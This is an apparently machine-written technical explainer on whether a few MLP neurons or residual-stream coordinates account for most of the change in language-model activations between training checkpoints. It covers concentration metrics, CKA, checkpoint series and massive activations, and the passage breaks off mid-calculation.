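# Whether a few neurons account for most of the change in a language model's activations during training

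## What changes inside a language model between two checkpoints

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. As the model processes a text, it produces activations, intermediate numbers that depend on both the weights and the text. Developers usually save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training. Anyone with two checkpoints of the same model can run the same text through both and compare the activations.

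Training has two broad phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word over a very large body of text. In fine-tuning, the developer trains it further on a smaller, more selective set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions. Activations change in both phases. A few neurons might account for most of that change regardless of the input text, but no study seems to have measured their share directly from one checkpoint to the next. The evidence comes from related measurements, such as how large particular activations grow or which neurons a model needs for a given task.

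### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words), looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives an influential description of how the layers connect. Each token has one running vector, the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in. The stream has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Each entry is a coordinate, which other authors call an "embedding dimension" or "hidden dimension".

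Each layer contains an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward) block. Attention moves information between tokens. At each position, it gives a weight to that position and every earlier one, then adds a weighted mix of what their streams contain to the current position's stream. This is how the vector for a pronoun can gain information about the noun it stands for.

The MLP block processes each token separately. Its many hidden units are called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of all the coordinates of the stream and applies a nonlinear function to it, and the result is the neuron's activation. The block then multiplies this activation by the neuron's output vector, which has as many coordinates as the stream, and adds the product to the stream. Many newer models use a variant called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two weighted sums and multiplies one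 by a nonlinear function of the other, but the output step is the same.

For example, OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing computer code, has 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,240 coordinates (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, *OpenCoder*, 2024). Each MLP block has 6,144 neurons, which makes 147,456 in the whole model.

Because every block only adds to the stream, the arithmetic of change is simple. After n layers, the stream vector for a token is

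h = e + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where e is the embedding, and the a's and m's are the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks. Computing h at a later checkpoint and subtracting h at an earlier one, for the same token of the same text, gives the change vector:

Δh = Δe + Δa₁ + Δm₁ + … + Δaₙ + Δmₙ

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a shift that an early layer introduces stays in the stream at every later layer unless one of those layers cancels it. A shift in the output of layer 1 also changes the input to layer 2, whose neurons' activations can then change even if their own weights have not. A large change in activations at layer 20 therefore does not necessarily mean that training changed layer 20's weights much.

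Comparing activations coordinate by coordinate makes sense only within one training run. Coordinate 57 at step 10,000 and coordinate 57 at step 11,000 are the same position in the same network, a thousand small updates apart. Two models that start from different random weights have no such correspondence between their coordinates.

### Two meanings of "neuron"

The literature uses the word "neuron" for two things, and readers can easily mistake a result about one for a result about the other. In *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) uses it to mean a hidden unit of an MLP block, which gives the count of 147,456. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025) defines the term the same way.

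An older line of work uses "neuron" differently, to mean a single dimension of a model's vectors. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018), an early study of single units in language and translation models, refers to "individual dimensions (neurons)" in the vectors a model learns. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, apply the word to any single output dimension of any component. A layer of BERT-base, a widely studied model from 2018, then has 768 neurons, which are residual-stream coordinates. Some writers still use the word this way. Caples and Neuhaus, in a post about unusually large coordinates, write of "neuron activations" in the residual stream. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, use the broadest definition, counting every row or column of the weight matrices, including those in attention. By that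 count, Llama 3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 1,245,184 neurons.

From here on, a neuron is a hidden unit of an MLP block, and an entry of the residual stream is a coordinate.

A change can be concentrated in a few neurons without being concentrated in a few coordinates, and vice versa. Suppose that one neuron's activation doubles between two checkpoints and nothing else changes. Its output vector generally has non-zero entries at all 2,240 coordinates, so the change comes from a single neuron but is spread across coordinates. Now suppose instead that the output vectors of thousands of neurons each change slightly at coordinate 100, all with the same sign. That change is confined to one coordinate, but no small group of neurons accounts for it.

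The architecture also gives less reason to expect change to concentrate in a few coordinates of the residual stream than in a few neurons. An MLP block applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but the architecture does nothing comparable for coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) point out in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that touches it to match, without changing the function the model computes. On this view, meaning should be carried by directions in activation space, which are usually weighted mixes of many coordinates. A typical direction has only about 1/√d of its length along any one of d coordinates, or about 2 percent for d = 2,240. In practice, though, some coordinates grow far larger than the rest, with values up to 20 times those of any other. If change does concentrate in a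 few coordinates, that is a fact about training that the architecture does not predict.

### The open checkpoint series

Most developers who publish a model's weights publish only the final ones, so much of the evidence about change during training comes from a few projects that also released intermediate copies. The most used is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023). It includes models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (individual weights), each trained once on a large collection of English text and once on a version without near-duplicates. Every model has 154 checkpoints: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps until step 143,000. A step covers about 2.1 million tokens. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 runs of models of up to 410 million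 parameters with different random seeds, so researchers can check whether a pattern comes from the training method or from chance in a single run.

OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI, covers larger models and longer training. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), came with more than 500 checkpoints at intervals of 1,000 steps, and *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) went up to 32 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. With *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released intermediate checkpoints from every stage of training, including pretraining, supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, so researchers can follow a single model from random weights through fine-tuning to the finished assistant.

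Fewer OpenCoder checkpoints are in use, but they are well spaced. Wilam used 35 from the pretraining of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the first 20 only 1,000 steps apart, and 24 from a final stretch in which the learning rate (the size of each update) falls. The earliest was saved after 4.19 billion tokens, when much of the structure had already formed. Pythia's closely spaced early checkpoints cover the period before that.

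Researchers rarely use every checkpoint, and their choice limits which changes they can see. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares Pythia, OLMo and the LLM360 models, using one checkpoint roughly every 20 billion tokens. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) uses 32 Pythia checkpoints, 20 of them from the first 7 percent of training (before step 10,000).

The early emphasis is sensible because change is very uneven over time. van der Wal and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict linguistic properties, such as parts of speech, from the activations, and measured the angle between the classifiers' subspaces at successive checkpoints. The angle rose until about step 1,000, stayed level until about step 10,000, and then fell to around 20 degrees by the end of training. The timing of change also varies with model size. *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) reports that nearly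 all layers of a 2.8-billion-parameter model resembled their final state within the first 20 percent of training, whereas most layers of a 160-million-parameter model differed from their final state for most of training.

Activations change much less during fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) compares activations before and after fine-tuning and finds cosine similarities above 0.96 throughout. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of 0.96 still leaves a change vector 28 percent as long as the activation (the square root of 2 − 2 × 0.96), which is large enough for a structured change. We can't tell from a single similarity score how the change is distributed across neurons.

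### Three versions of the claim

"A few neurons account for most of the change" bundles together three claims, which apply equally to coordinates:

- Concentration: for a given text, a few units hold most of the change.
- Consistency: the same few units hold it for every text.
- Importance: those few units matter for what the model does.

Concentration can be measured as the share of the total squared change that falls in a few coordinates. The hidden state of the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model has 2,048 coordinates, so if the change were spread evenly, any ten of them would account for about half a percent of the total. If ten accounted for 80 percent, the change would clearly be concentrated.

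The change in activations can be concentrated in a few coordinates for each text without being consistent across texts. For example, the activations might change mostly at one set of ten coordinates for a poem and at a different ten for a piece of Python code, so tracking any fixed set of ten would miss most of the change. A change can also be identical for every text without being concentrated, if training adds the same vector to every activation and that vector has entries of similar size at all 2,048 coordinates. Even a change that is consistent across texts may not be consistent over time, since the coordinates that change most between steps 1,000 and 2,000 need not be the ones that change most near the end of training.

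Importance is the most independent of the three. Later layers might not use a coordinate that has grown enormously, or might rescale it to cancel the growth, while a small shift in a neuron that nobody is examining might change the model's answer. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) measures change and importance separately, with one score for how much the attention patterns change in fine-tuning and another for how much each component contributes to the result.

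Wilam's results on OpenCoder give good reason not to assume that the neurons that change most are the most important. For each of 169 constructs of the Python language, such as the keyword "for", Wilam tracked the 5 percent of neurons that respond most strongly to it. All 169 sets were still gaining and losing neurons at the last checkpoint. Yet for the 16 constructs whose grammar fixes a next token, the model's accuracy at predicting that token had largely stopped improving within the first 4 percent of training. The set of neurons that carry a function can evidently change a great deal while the function stays the same. These results do not refute the claim that the neurons that change most are the most important, because Wilam ranked neurons by how strongly they respond to a construct and not by how much they changed, but the claim needs its own test.

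### What would follow if the claim held

If all three versions were true, one could follow a training run by recording a few dozen numbers at each checkpoint, instead of the 147,456 neuron activations per token that even a small model like OpenCoder-1.5B produces. A sudden change in one of those numbers would be a reason to look closer. This could also help with safety. The LessWrong post *training process transparency through gradient* raises the possibility that some defects arising during training could be identified only by watching them form gradually. The post's approach was to record every parameter change over a full run, which was feasible because the models had three layers.

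Editing would become easier too. A developer who disliked a change from training could turn down the few units responsible, or retrain only those. Some results make this more plausible. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. Ji and colleagues, who define neurons more broadly, found that silencing 90 selected neurons in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B cut its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 71 percent to zero, while silencing 90 random ones barely changed it. They also fine-tuned models by updating only the weights of such selected neurons, and got larger gains in mathematics than from updating all the weights.

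These are striking numbers, and I would guess they are part of why the strong claim seems plausible to people.

But both studies chose neurons by how active they were or how much they contributed to a task in a finished model, not by how much they had changed between checkpoints. So neither study shows that the neurons that change most are the ones worth watching or editing.

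## How to measure whether change is concentrated

To measure concentration at one layer of the residual stream, a researcher needs two checkpoints and a set of texts. The steps are:

1. Run both checkpoints on the same texts and save the layer's vector for every token.
2. For each token, subtract the earlier vector from the later one to get the change vector.
3. Square every entry of every change vector.
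4. Average the squares over all tokens. Each coordinate j now has one number, its mean squared change mⱼ.
5. Rank the coordinates by mⱼ.

Without the squaring, a rise on one text would cancel a fall on another. Squares also add up: the sum of all the m's is the average squared length of the change vector, so each coordinate holds a definite share of it. The top-k share is the part that the k highest-ranked coordinates hold:

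top-k share = (sum of the k largest m's) / (sum of all the m's)

This depends on k, and no value of k is the natural one. The effective number of coordinates avoids the choice:

effective number = (Σ mⱼ)² / Σ mⱼ²

If n coordinates change equally and the rest do not change, the effective number is n, so it ranges from 1 to the total number of coordinates. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi et al., 2022) uses the same formula, called the participation ratio, to estimate how many dimensions a layer's activations effectively occupy.

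The same steps work for neurons, but the scale of a neuron's activation can be arbitrary. In a network whose nonlinear function sets negative values to zero, doubling a neuron's input weights and halving its output vector doubles its activation without changing what the network computes. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) lists this rescaling among the symmetries of such networks. It is safer to measure how far the neuron's contribution to the stream, which is its activation times its output vector, moves between checkpoints. Contributions from different neurons can cancel, though, so their squared changes need not add up to the squared change in the stream.

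### Two senses of "regardless of the input"

A coordinate can have a high mean squared change even if it changes on only a few texts. One that changes by 300 on one text in a hundred, and not at all on the others, has a mean squared change of 900, the same as one that changes by 30 on every text.

The weaker sense of "regardless of the input" is consistency, defined earlier as the same coordinates ranking highest for every text. One can test this by ranking the coordinates separately for each text and computing the overlap between the top-k sets, which is the fraction of the k coordinates that two texts share. Two random sets of ten coordinates out of 2,048 would share about half a percent of their members on average, so even a modest overlap can be far above chance.

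Some studies instead report the Jaccard index, which divides the number of shared members by the number that appear in either set and gives lower values. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies it to the features of a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Over a run of reinforcement learning, the index between the current and original sets of active features fell from 1.0 to 0.716, which the paper describes as roughly 28 percent turnover. But if the two sets are the same size, an index of 0.716 means that 83 percent of the original features are still active and only 17 percent are no longer active.

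In the stronger sense, a coordinate moves by the same signed amount on every text. The measure is the squared mean change divided by the mean squared change. This ratio is 1 if the coordinate always moves by +30. If it moves by +10 on half the texts and +50 on the other half, the ratio is 900/1,300, or 0.69. If it moves by +30 on half the texts and −30 on the other half, the ratio is 0, even though the coordinate ranks at the top every time.

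For a whole layer, the share of the change that is a constant shift equals the squared length of the average change vector divided by the average squared length of the change vectors. This share matters in practice because adding a single fixed vector to the old model's activations can reproduce a constant shift, but it can't reproduce a change that raises a coordinate on some texts and lowers it on others.

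### A worked example

Suppose a layer has 1,000 coordinates. Between two checkpoints, one coordinate changes by 30 and each of the other 999 changes by 1.

Suppose one of 1,000 coordinates changes by 30 and the other 999 change by 1 each. The squared changes are 900 for the large coordinate and 999 for the others combined, so the large one's share is 900/1,899, or 47 percent. The effective number of coordinates is 1,899² / (900² + 999), or about 4.4. By absolute change, the large coordinate's share is only 30/1,029, or 2.9 percent. Now suppose the large coordinate ordinarily varies across tokens with a standard deviation of 30, and each of the others with a standard deviation of 1. Dividing each change by its coordinate's standard deviation makes all 1,000 changes equal, so the large coordinate's share is 0.1 percent.

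The top five coordinates hold less than 48 percent of the squared change, even though the effective number is 4.4. It takes 51 coordinates to reach half and 811 to reach 90 percent. The formula for the effective number gives so much weight to the largest entry that a long, flat tail hardly affects the result, so a study should also report top-k shares for several values of k.

The result also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the axes can give the same change vector an entry of about 1.4 on every axis, which makes the effective number 1,000. A different rotation can point one axis along the vector, so that this axis holds all of the change.

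| Measure | Top share | Effective number | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared change | 47% | 4.4 | Which coordinates make up the length of the change vector? |
| Absolute change | 2.9% | 558 | How is the total movement divided among coordinates? |
| Change divided by ordinary spread | 0.1% | 1,000 | Which coordinates moved unusually far for them? |
| Squared change along the best-fitting axis | 100% | 1 | Do a few directions describe the change? |

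For a single change vector, the last answer is always yes. The question becomes informative only with the change vectors of many tokens.

### Scale

The gap between 47 percent and 0.1 percent matters more because coordinates in many models differ in scale. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) finds activations of around 8,000 in Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-1.5B, while the largest values in Llama-3-8B and a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model reach only 30 to 40, in the final layers. If an activation of 8,000 changes by 1 percent, or 80, its squared change is 6,400, the same as the total for 6,400 coordinates that each change by 1. The top-k share in such a model may therefore be high only because some coordinates have large activations.

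Dividing by each coordinate's spread also has drawbacks. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) argues that scale carries information, because networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) and gradient descent learns fastest along high-variance directions of its input. Dividing by spread discards this information and inflates coordinates that barely vary. More generally, the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) points out that normalizing activations before a comparison changes which differences the comparison can detect.

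To find which coordinates training has made large, a study should divide both checkpoints' activations by each coordinate's spread at the earlier checkpoint. If it divided each checkpoint's activations by that checkpoint's own spread, a coordinate whose spread grew from 1 to 30 would have a spread of 1 at both checkpoints, and the growth would not show up.

It makes sense to report both the raw and rescaled shares. If both are high, the evidence for concentration is strong. If only the raw share is high, a few coordinates account for most of the change vector's length but have not moved unusually far relative to their scale.

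### Axes

Because the residual stream has no built-in axes, a concentrated result needs a baseline. Applying the same random rotation to all the change vectors and recomputing the shares provides a suitable one. Even a change in a random direction is spread unevenly across the coordinates. With 1,000 coordinates, a fixed shift in a random direction typically puts about 8 percent of its squared length on the top ten, and its effective number of coordinates is about 333. Averaging over more texts does not reduce this unevenness, because the shift is the same on every text. A top-ten share of 80 percent would therefore be evidence that some coordinates are special, but a share of 8 percent is not.

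Researchers can also measure whether change is concentrated in a few directions by finding the principal axes of the change vectors and applying the same effective-number formula to the amount of squared change along each. The effective number of directions is never higher than the effective number of coordinates, and it can be far lower. Change that lies in a few coordinates therefore also lies in a few directions, but change in a few directions can be spread across many coordinates. For example, *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) finds that the drift of hidden states during fine-tuning is low-dimensional in terms of principal components. This is evidence that the change lies in a few directions, but it doesn't show whether a few coordinates hold the change.

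Training can also rotate the whole representation relative to the coordinate axes. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model at one layer. A sparse autoencoder trained on one checkpoint failed on the other, with an explained variance of −0.86, which is worse than always guessing the average activation. After a single rotation that best aligned the two sets of activations, explained variance rose to 0.73. This rotation was about half as far from the identity as a random rotation would be. The result comes from one pair of checkpoints of one small model, but it suggests that much of the long-run change can be a rotation that mixes many coordinates, which would make the top-k share low.

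### The controls a sound study needs

Running the same checkpoint twice on the same text gives the same activations apart from rounding, so the main uncertainty comes from the choice of texts. A researcher can measure it by drawing two sets of texts in the same way, computing the ranking on each, and comparing the rankings. Their disagreement is the noise floor, which any difference between kinds of text or stages of training should exceed. Wilam, for instance, drew every set of prompts twice and measured all changes against the disagreement between the draws. The signed ratio also has a noise floor, because 100 independent texts would give a ratio of about 0.01 even if the changes were purely random in sign.

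Using the same texts to choose the top coordinates and to compute their share of the change overestimates that share, because some coordinates rank high by chance. For example, in a single change vector with 1,000 independent random entries, the top ten hold about 8 percent of the squared change, but the same ten would hold about 1 percent on fresh texts. Ranking the coordinates on one set of texts and computing their share on another avoids this bias. If the second set is a different kind of text, such as code instead of prose, this also tests whether the ranking depends on the kind of text.

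Measurements of concentration should use comparable gaps between checkpoints, because the length of the gap affects the result. Suppose one coordinate drifts steadily while 999 others jitter at random, and each of the 1,000 coordinates moves by about 1 over 1,000 steps. The drifting coordinate then accounts for 0.1 percent of the squared change. Over 100,000 steps it moves by 100, but the others move by only about 10, because random jitter grows with the square root of time. The drifting coordinate's share rises to 9 percent only because the gap is longer.

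Published checkpoints can be unevenly spaced, which makes it easy to mistakenly compare changes over different numbers of training steps. The OLMo 3 list in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) includes neighboring checkpoints 512,000 steps apart and others 814 steps apart. In the later part of Wilam's series, the gap grows from 5,000 to 91,000 steps, so Wilam compared only pairs separated by similar numbers of steps.

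Change in single neurons is hard to measure, as an early attempt shows. In *TX-Ray*, Rethmeier, Saxena and Augenstein (2019) trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, with 1,500 hidden units. They recorded which unit responded most strongly to each token, and described each unit by the mix of tokens it responded to. The average distance between a unit's mixes was 99.92 percent smaller from epoch 48 to epoch 49 than from epoch 1 to epoch 48 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). Change surely slowed, but we can't tell by how much from this figure because it compares one epoch with 47.

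Evenly spaced checkpoints such as Pythia's avoid the problem for most of training, but one every 1,000 steps is too few for the start. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) finds that in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of different generated tokens fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to about 0.43 at step 600, a drop that measurements starting at step 1,000 would miss.

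A study should report the first token of each text separately and leave it out of the pooled figures, because in many models a few coordinates take enormous values there that they do not take elsewhere. Suppose that in a text of 128 tokens, one coordinate changes by 1,000 at the first token, and the other 127 tokens all have the change vector from the worked example. That single entry holds about 81 percent of the squared change in the whole text, so a study that pooled all positions would report extreme concentration because of one token.

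### Whole-layer measures

Most studies of change during training have used a single score to compare whole layers. The simplest such score is the cosine similarity between a token's activation at one checkpoint and its activation at another. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) defines drift as 1 minus the average of this cosine and compares Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning. Across 400 prompts, drift at the final layer was 0.511, which means the average cosine was 0.489. The cosines in the fine-tuning study mentioned earlier were above 0.96, so fine-tuning can change activations substantially in some cases and only slightly in others.

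Neither figure shows which coordinates changed. Adding the change vector from the worked example at a right angle to an activation of length 100 gives a cosine of 0.92 between the original activation and the new one. Any other change vector of the same length and at a right angle to the activation gives the same cosine, whether it changes one coordinate or all 1,000.

Large coordinates can distort the cosine too. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extracts directions for negation and finds that, in Google's Gemma models, single coordinates are so large that they dominate the length of these directions and make them look more alike across languages than they otherwise would. The study sets these coordinates to zero before computing similarities.

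Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced for comparing networks, does not compare activations token by token. It asks whether tokens that are similar to each other in one model are also similar to each other in the other. Put the activations of n tokens into the rows of a matrix X for one checkpoint and Y for the other, and subtract each column's average. Linear CKA is then

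CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match, up to an overall scale, and 0 if they are unrelated.

Rotating either set of activations doesn't change their CKA score. This makes CKA useful for comparing networks whose coordinates don't correspond, but it also means CKA can't identify which coordinates changed, since a rotation can move all of the change from one coordinate to a thousand without altering the score. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) similarly notes that a pure rotation would leave CKA near 1 no matter how far cosine similarity fell. CKA also doesn't detect constant shifts. If training only adds the same vector to every activation, subtracting the column averages removes it, and the score is 1.

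When coordinates differ in scale, CKA mostly reflects the largest ones. For example, a model might have 1,000 uncorrelated coordinates, one with a standard deviation of 30 and the rest with a standard deviation of 1. With enough tokens, replacing the 999 small ones with unrelated values gives a CKA of 0.999, while replacing only the large one gives about 0.001. This happens because, as one principal component comes to hold nearly all the variance, CKA approaches the squared cosine between the two models' leading components (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022, *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*).

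A few unusual inputs can have the same effect. In the image networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, large blocks of layers looked nearly identical under CKA because of a small group of images, often with the same background color. Leaving out the most dominant 10 percent of images removed the pattern in all three training runs they examined, and leaving out 1 percent was enough in one of them. Davari and colleagues proved that moving a single input's activations far enough away can push CKA close to zero, even when those of every other input stay the same. In a language model, the first token is an obvious candidate for such an outlier.

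*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) removes the five highest-variance coordinates before computing CKA. That is reasonable for its purpose, comparing a model's activations on clean and corrupted text. But a study of concentration would need to report CKA both with and without those coordinates, because they could be the ones that account for most of the change.

CKA also needs enough data, because its standard version overstates similarity when coordinates outnumber tokens. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) shows that a debiased version correctly gives no similarity between random matrices. CKA can also contradict cosine similarity, even on the same data and model. Using one model and 164 programming problems, *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) finds that Python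 is unusually close to other programming languages by averaged cosine but unusually far from them by CKA.

### What the early studies found

*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) measured change with a method related to CKA. It computed the cosine similarity of every pair among 5,000 tokens, first in the original model and then in the fine-tuned one, and correlated the two sets of similarities. Most of the change was in the top layers of BERT, which has twelve. After training on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation at the second-to-last layer was still 0.84. Training on question answering barely changed the model through layer 7, whereas training on grammatical parsing changed it from layer 4 or 5 upward.

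Merchant and colleagues also varied the texts and found that activations changed considerably more on text from the fine-tuning task than on Wikipedia sentences, so the amount of change in those models depended on the input. The same coordinates could still have changed the most on both kinds of text, and a score for the whole layer cannot rule that out.

*Tending Towards Stability* (2024) also used CKA and found that larger Pythia models settle sooner during pretraining. It compared the outputs of each attention and MLP block with those at the last checkpoint. After 20 percent of training, the average CKA similarity in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention blocks, against about 0.5 in the two smallest models. Earlier layers settled before later ones at every model size.

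These results are good evidence of when and in what order layers settle, but weak evidence of how many coordinates are still changing. A score of 0.8 could mean that every coordinate is fairly close to its final behavior, or that a few high-variance coordinates have settled while hundreds of others have not. To distinguish the two, someone would have to compute the change in each coordinate at the same checkpoints.

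## A few coordinates of the residual stream grow very large in pretraining

At the start of pretraining, no coordinate of the residual stream is much larger than the rest. By the end, in most models researchers have examined, one or two coordinates reach hundreds or thousands of times the typical size at a few tokens. Because these coordinates started small, almost all of their final size comes from training, so their growth is the strongest evidence that a few coordinates account for much of the change in activations.

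### Massive activations

In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) named these large values "massive activations". An entry of the residual stream qualifies if its absolute value exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median for that layer and text. In Meta's LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 entries per layer, and at most four of them are massive. In one example, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2.

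Massive activations occur at fixed coordinates and only at certain tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, they are always at coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first period or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, they are at coordinates 2100 and 4743 of the first token, whatever that token is. Some other models, such as Mixtral-8x7B, also have them at words like "and" and "of". They typically appear in an early layer (layer 2 in LLaMA2-7B) and keep nearly the same value until the last few layers.

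These large values vary little from one input text to another. Over 100 texts, the largest entry in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141. If it was near zero before training, the square of its mean change divided by the mean of its squared change is 0.997, close to the maximum of 1. An entry at the edge of the top 1 percent by size averaged −0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.6, which gives a ratio of about 0.05.

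The value depends heavily on the position in the text, however, and at most other tokens the same coordinate has an ordinary value. If a coordinate changes by 2,557 at the first token of a 100-token text and not at all elsewhere, its ratio over all the tokens is 0.01. Massive activations are independent of the input in that almost any text produces them, but they are not a shift that every token shares.

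Sun and colleagues also tested how much the massive activations matter by setting them to zero in the layer where they first appear. LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five question-answering tests fell from 69 percent to 37 percent, about what guessing would give. Zeroing the same number of median-sized entries did not lower accuracy. Replacing the massive activations with their averages over 100 texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94 percent against 68.95 before. So the model depends on these entries, but only as constants that carry almost no information about the particular text.

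The same researchers trained a small GPT-2 model with extra learnable constants in its attention blocks. It performed as well as the standard version and developed no massive activations, so the constant does not have to be in a residual-stream coordinate.

The damage from removing them varies widely between models. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, repeated the test on a broader set and measured perplexity, a score for next-token prediction in which lower is better. These are some of their results on Wikipedia text:

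| Model | Original perplexity | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 | 7.14 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 | 10.89 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 | 5.49 |

They found no clear indicator of which models would break. They also found no massive activations in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, so a capable model doesn't need them. In Phi-4 and Gemma-3-12B, the entries are enormous but have almost no effect on the output.

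### How they grow during training

Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, tracked the growth of these large coordinates in nine Pythia models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. They ran ten text samples through at least 37 checkpoints of each model and divided the largest absolute entry in each layer by the layer's median. Ten samples is few, but the ratio varied by only about 4 to 7 percent between samples.

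Massive activations were absent at initialization. By the end of training, the top-to-median ratio had reached 83 in the 14-million-parameter model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion one and 3,200 in the 12-billion one. The smallest model doesn't meet the original definition, so the researchers tracked the largest entry whatever its size. They recorded the entry's size but not its coordinate, so their curves can't show whether the same coordinate was largest throughout.

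One formula fits nearly all the curves:

f(t) = A · exp(−λx) · log(x) + K, where x = γt + t₀

In this formula, t is the training step and f(t) is the ratio. A sets the height of the curve, λ sets the rate of decay, and K is the level the ratio approaches. γ stretches the time axis and t₀ shifts it. The formula has a mean R² of 0.984 when fitted separately to each of 188 layers, where 1 would be a perfect fit. The researchers chose it after looking at the curves and have no theory of why it should hold, so it is best read as a summary of the curves.

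The curves have two typical shapes. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio rises quickly, peaks within about the first 60,000 steps, and then declines. In the middle layers, λ has little effect, and the ratio grows roughly with the logarithm of the step until training ends, so it rises about as much between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

The growth begins very early in training. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examined a few checkpoints of three Pythia models and found that the first token's vector was already unusually long around step 1,000. The previous checkpoint they examined was step 1, so the growth could have started at any point in between.

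Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues also tried to predict the five parameters from design choices such as the model's width, depth and number of attention heads. The best predictor of K had an R² of 0.85 on held-out layers, but γ, which governs the timing, was close to unpredictable (R² of 0.06). All the layers come from nine models with similar proportions, so even the result for K may not hold for other model families.

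Pythia's training ends after about 300 billion tokens, which is short by current standards. *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from four checkpoints of Ling-mini, an open model trained for far longer. Its largest activation rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion tokens to 9,024 after 10 trillion, 9,600 after 15 trillion and 10,240 after 20 trillion, a 1.34-fold increase overall. A logarithmic curve through the first and last values comes within about 1 percent of the two in between.

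That is a close match for a different model at much larger scale, though four points are too few to establish a law. In other models, the maximum varied by up to about 10 percent when the survey used smaller samples of text.

### How much of the change a massive activation could hold

Two studies come close to measuring the top-k share of the change in activations between checkpoints. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) correlates the activations of OLMo 2 across checkpoints and finds that they change in distinct phases, but it treats the activations as a whole. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) computes how much of the variance is in the most variable coordinates, but it compares trained transformers with random ones rather than different checkpoints.

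The published ratios still allow a rough estimate. The following is arithmetic for Pythia-1.4B, not a measurement:

1. The largest entry is 2,350 times the median absolute value.
2. If the other entries are roughly normal around zero with standard deviation σ, their median absolute value is about 0.674σ. The largest entry is then about 1,585σ, and its square is about 2.51 million σ².
3. The model's residual stream has 2,048 coordinates, so a 100-token text has 204,800 entries in a layer. Their squares add up to about 0.20 million σ².
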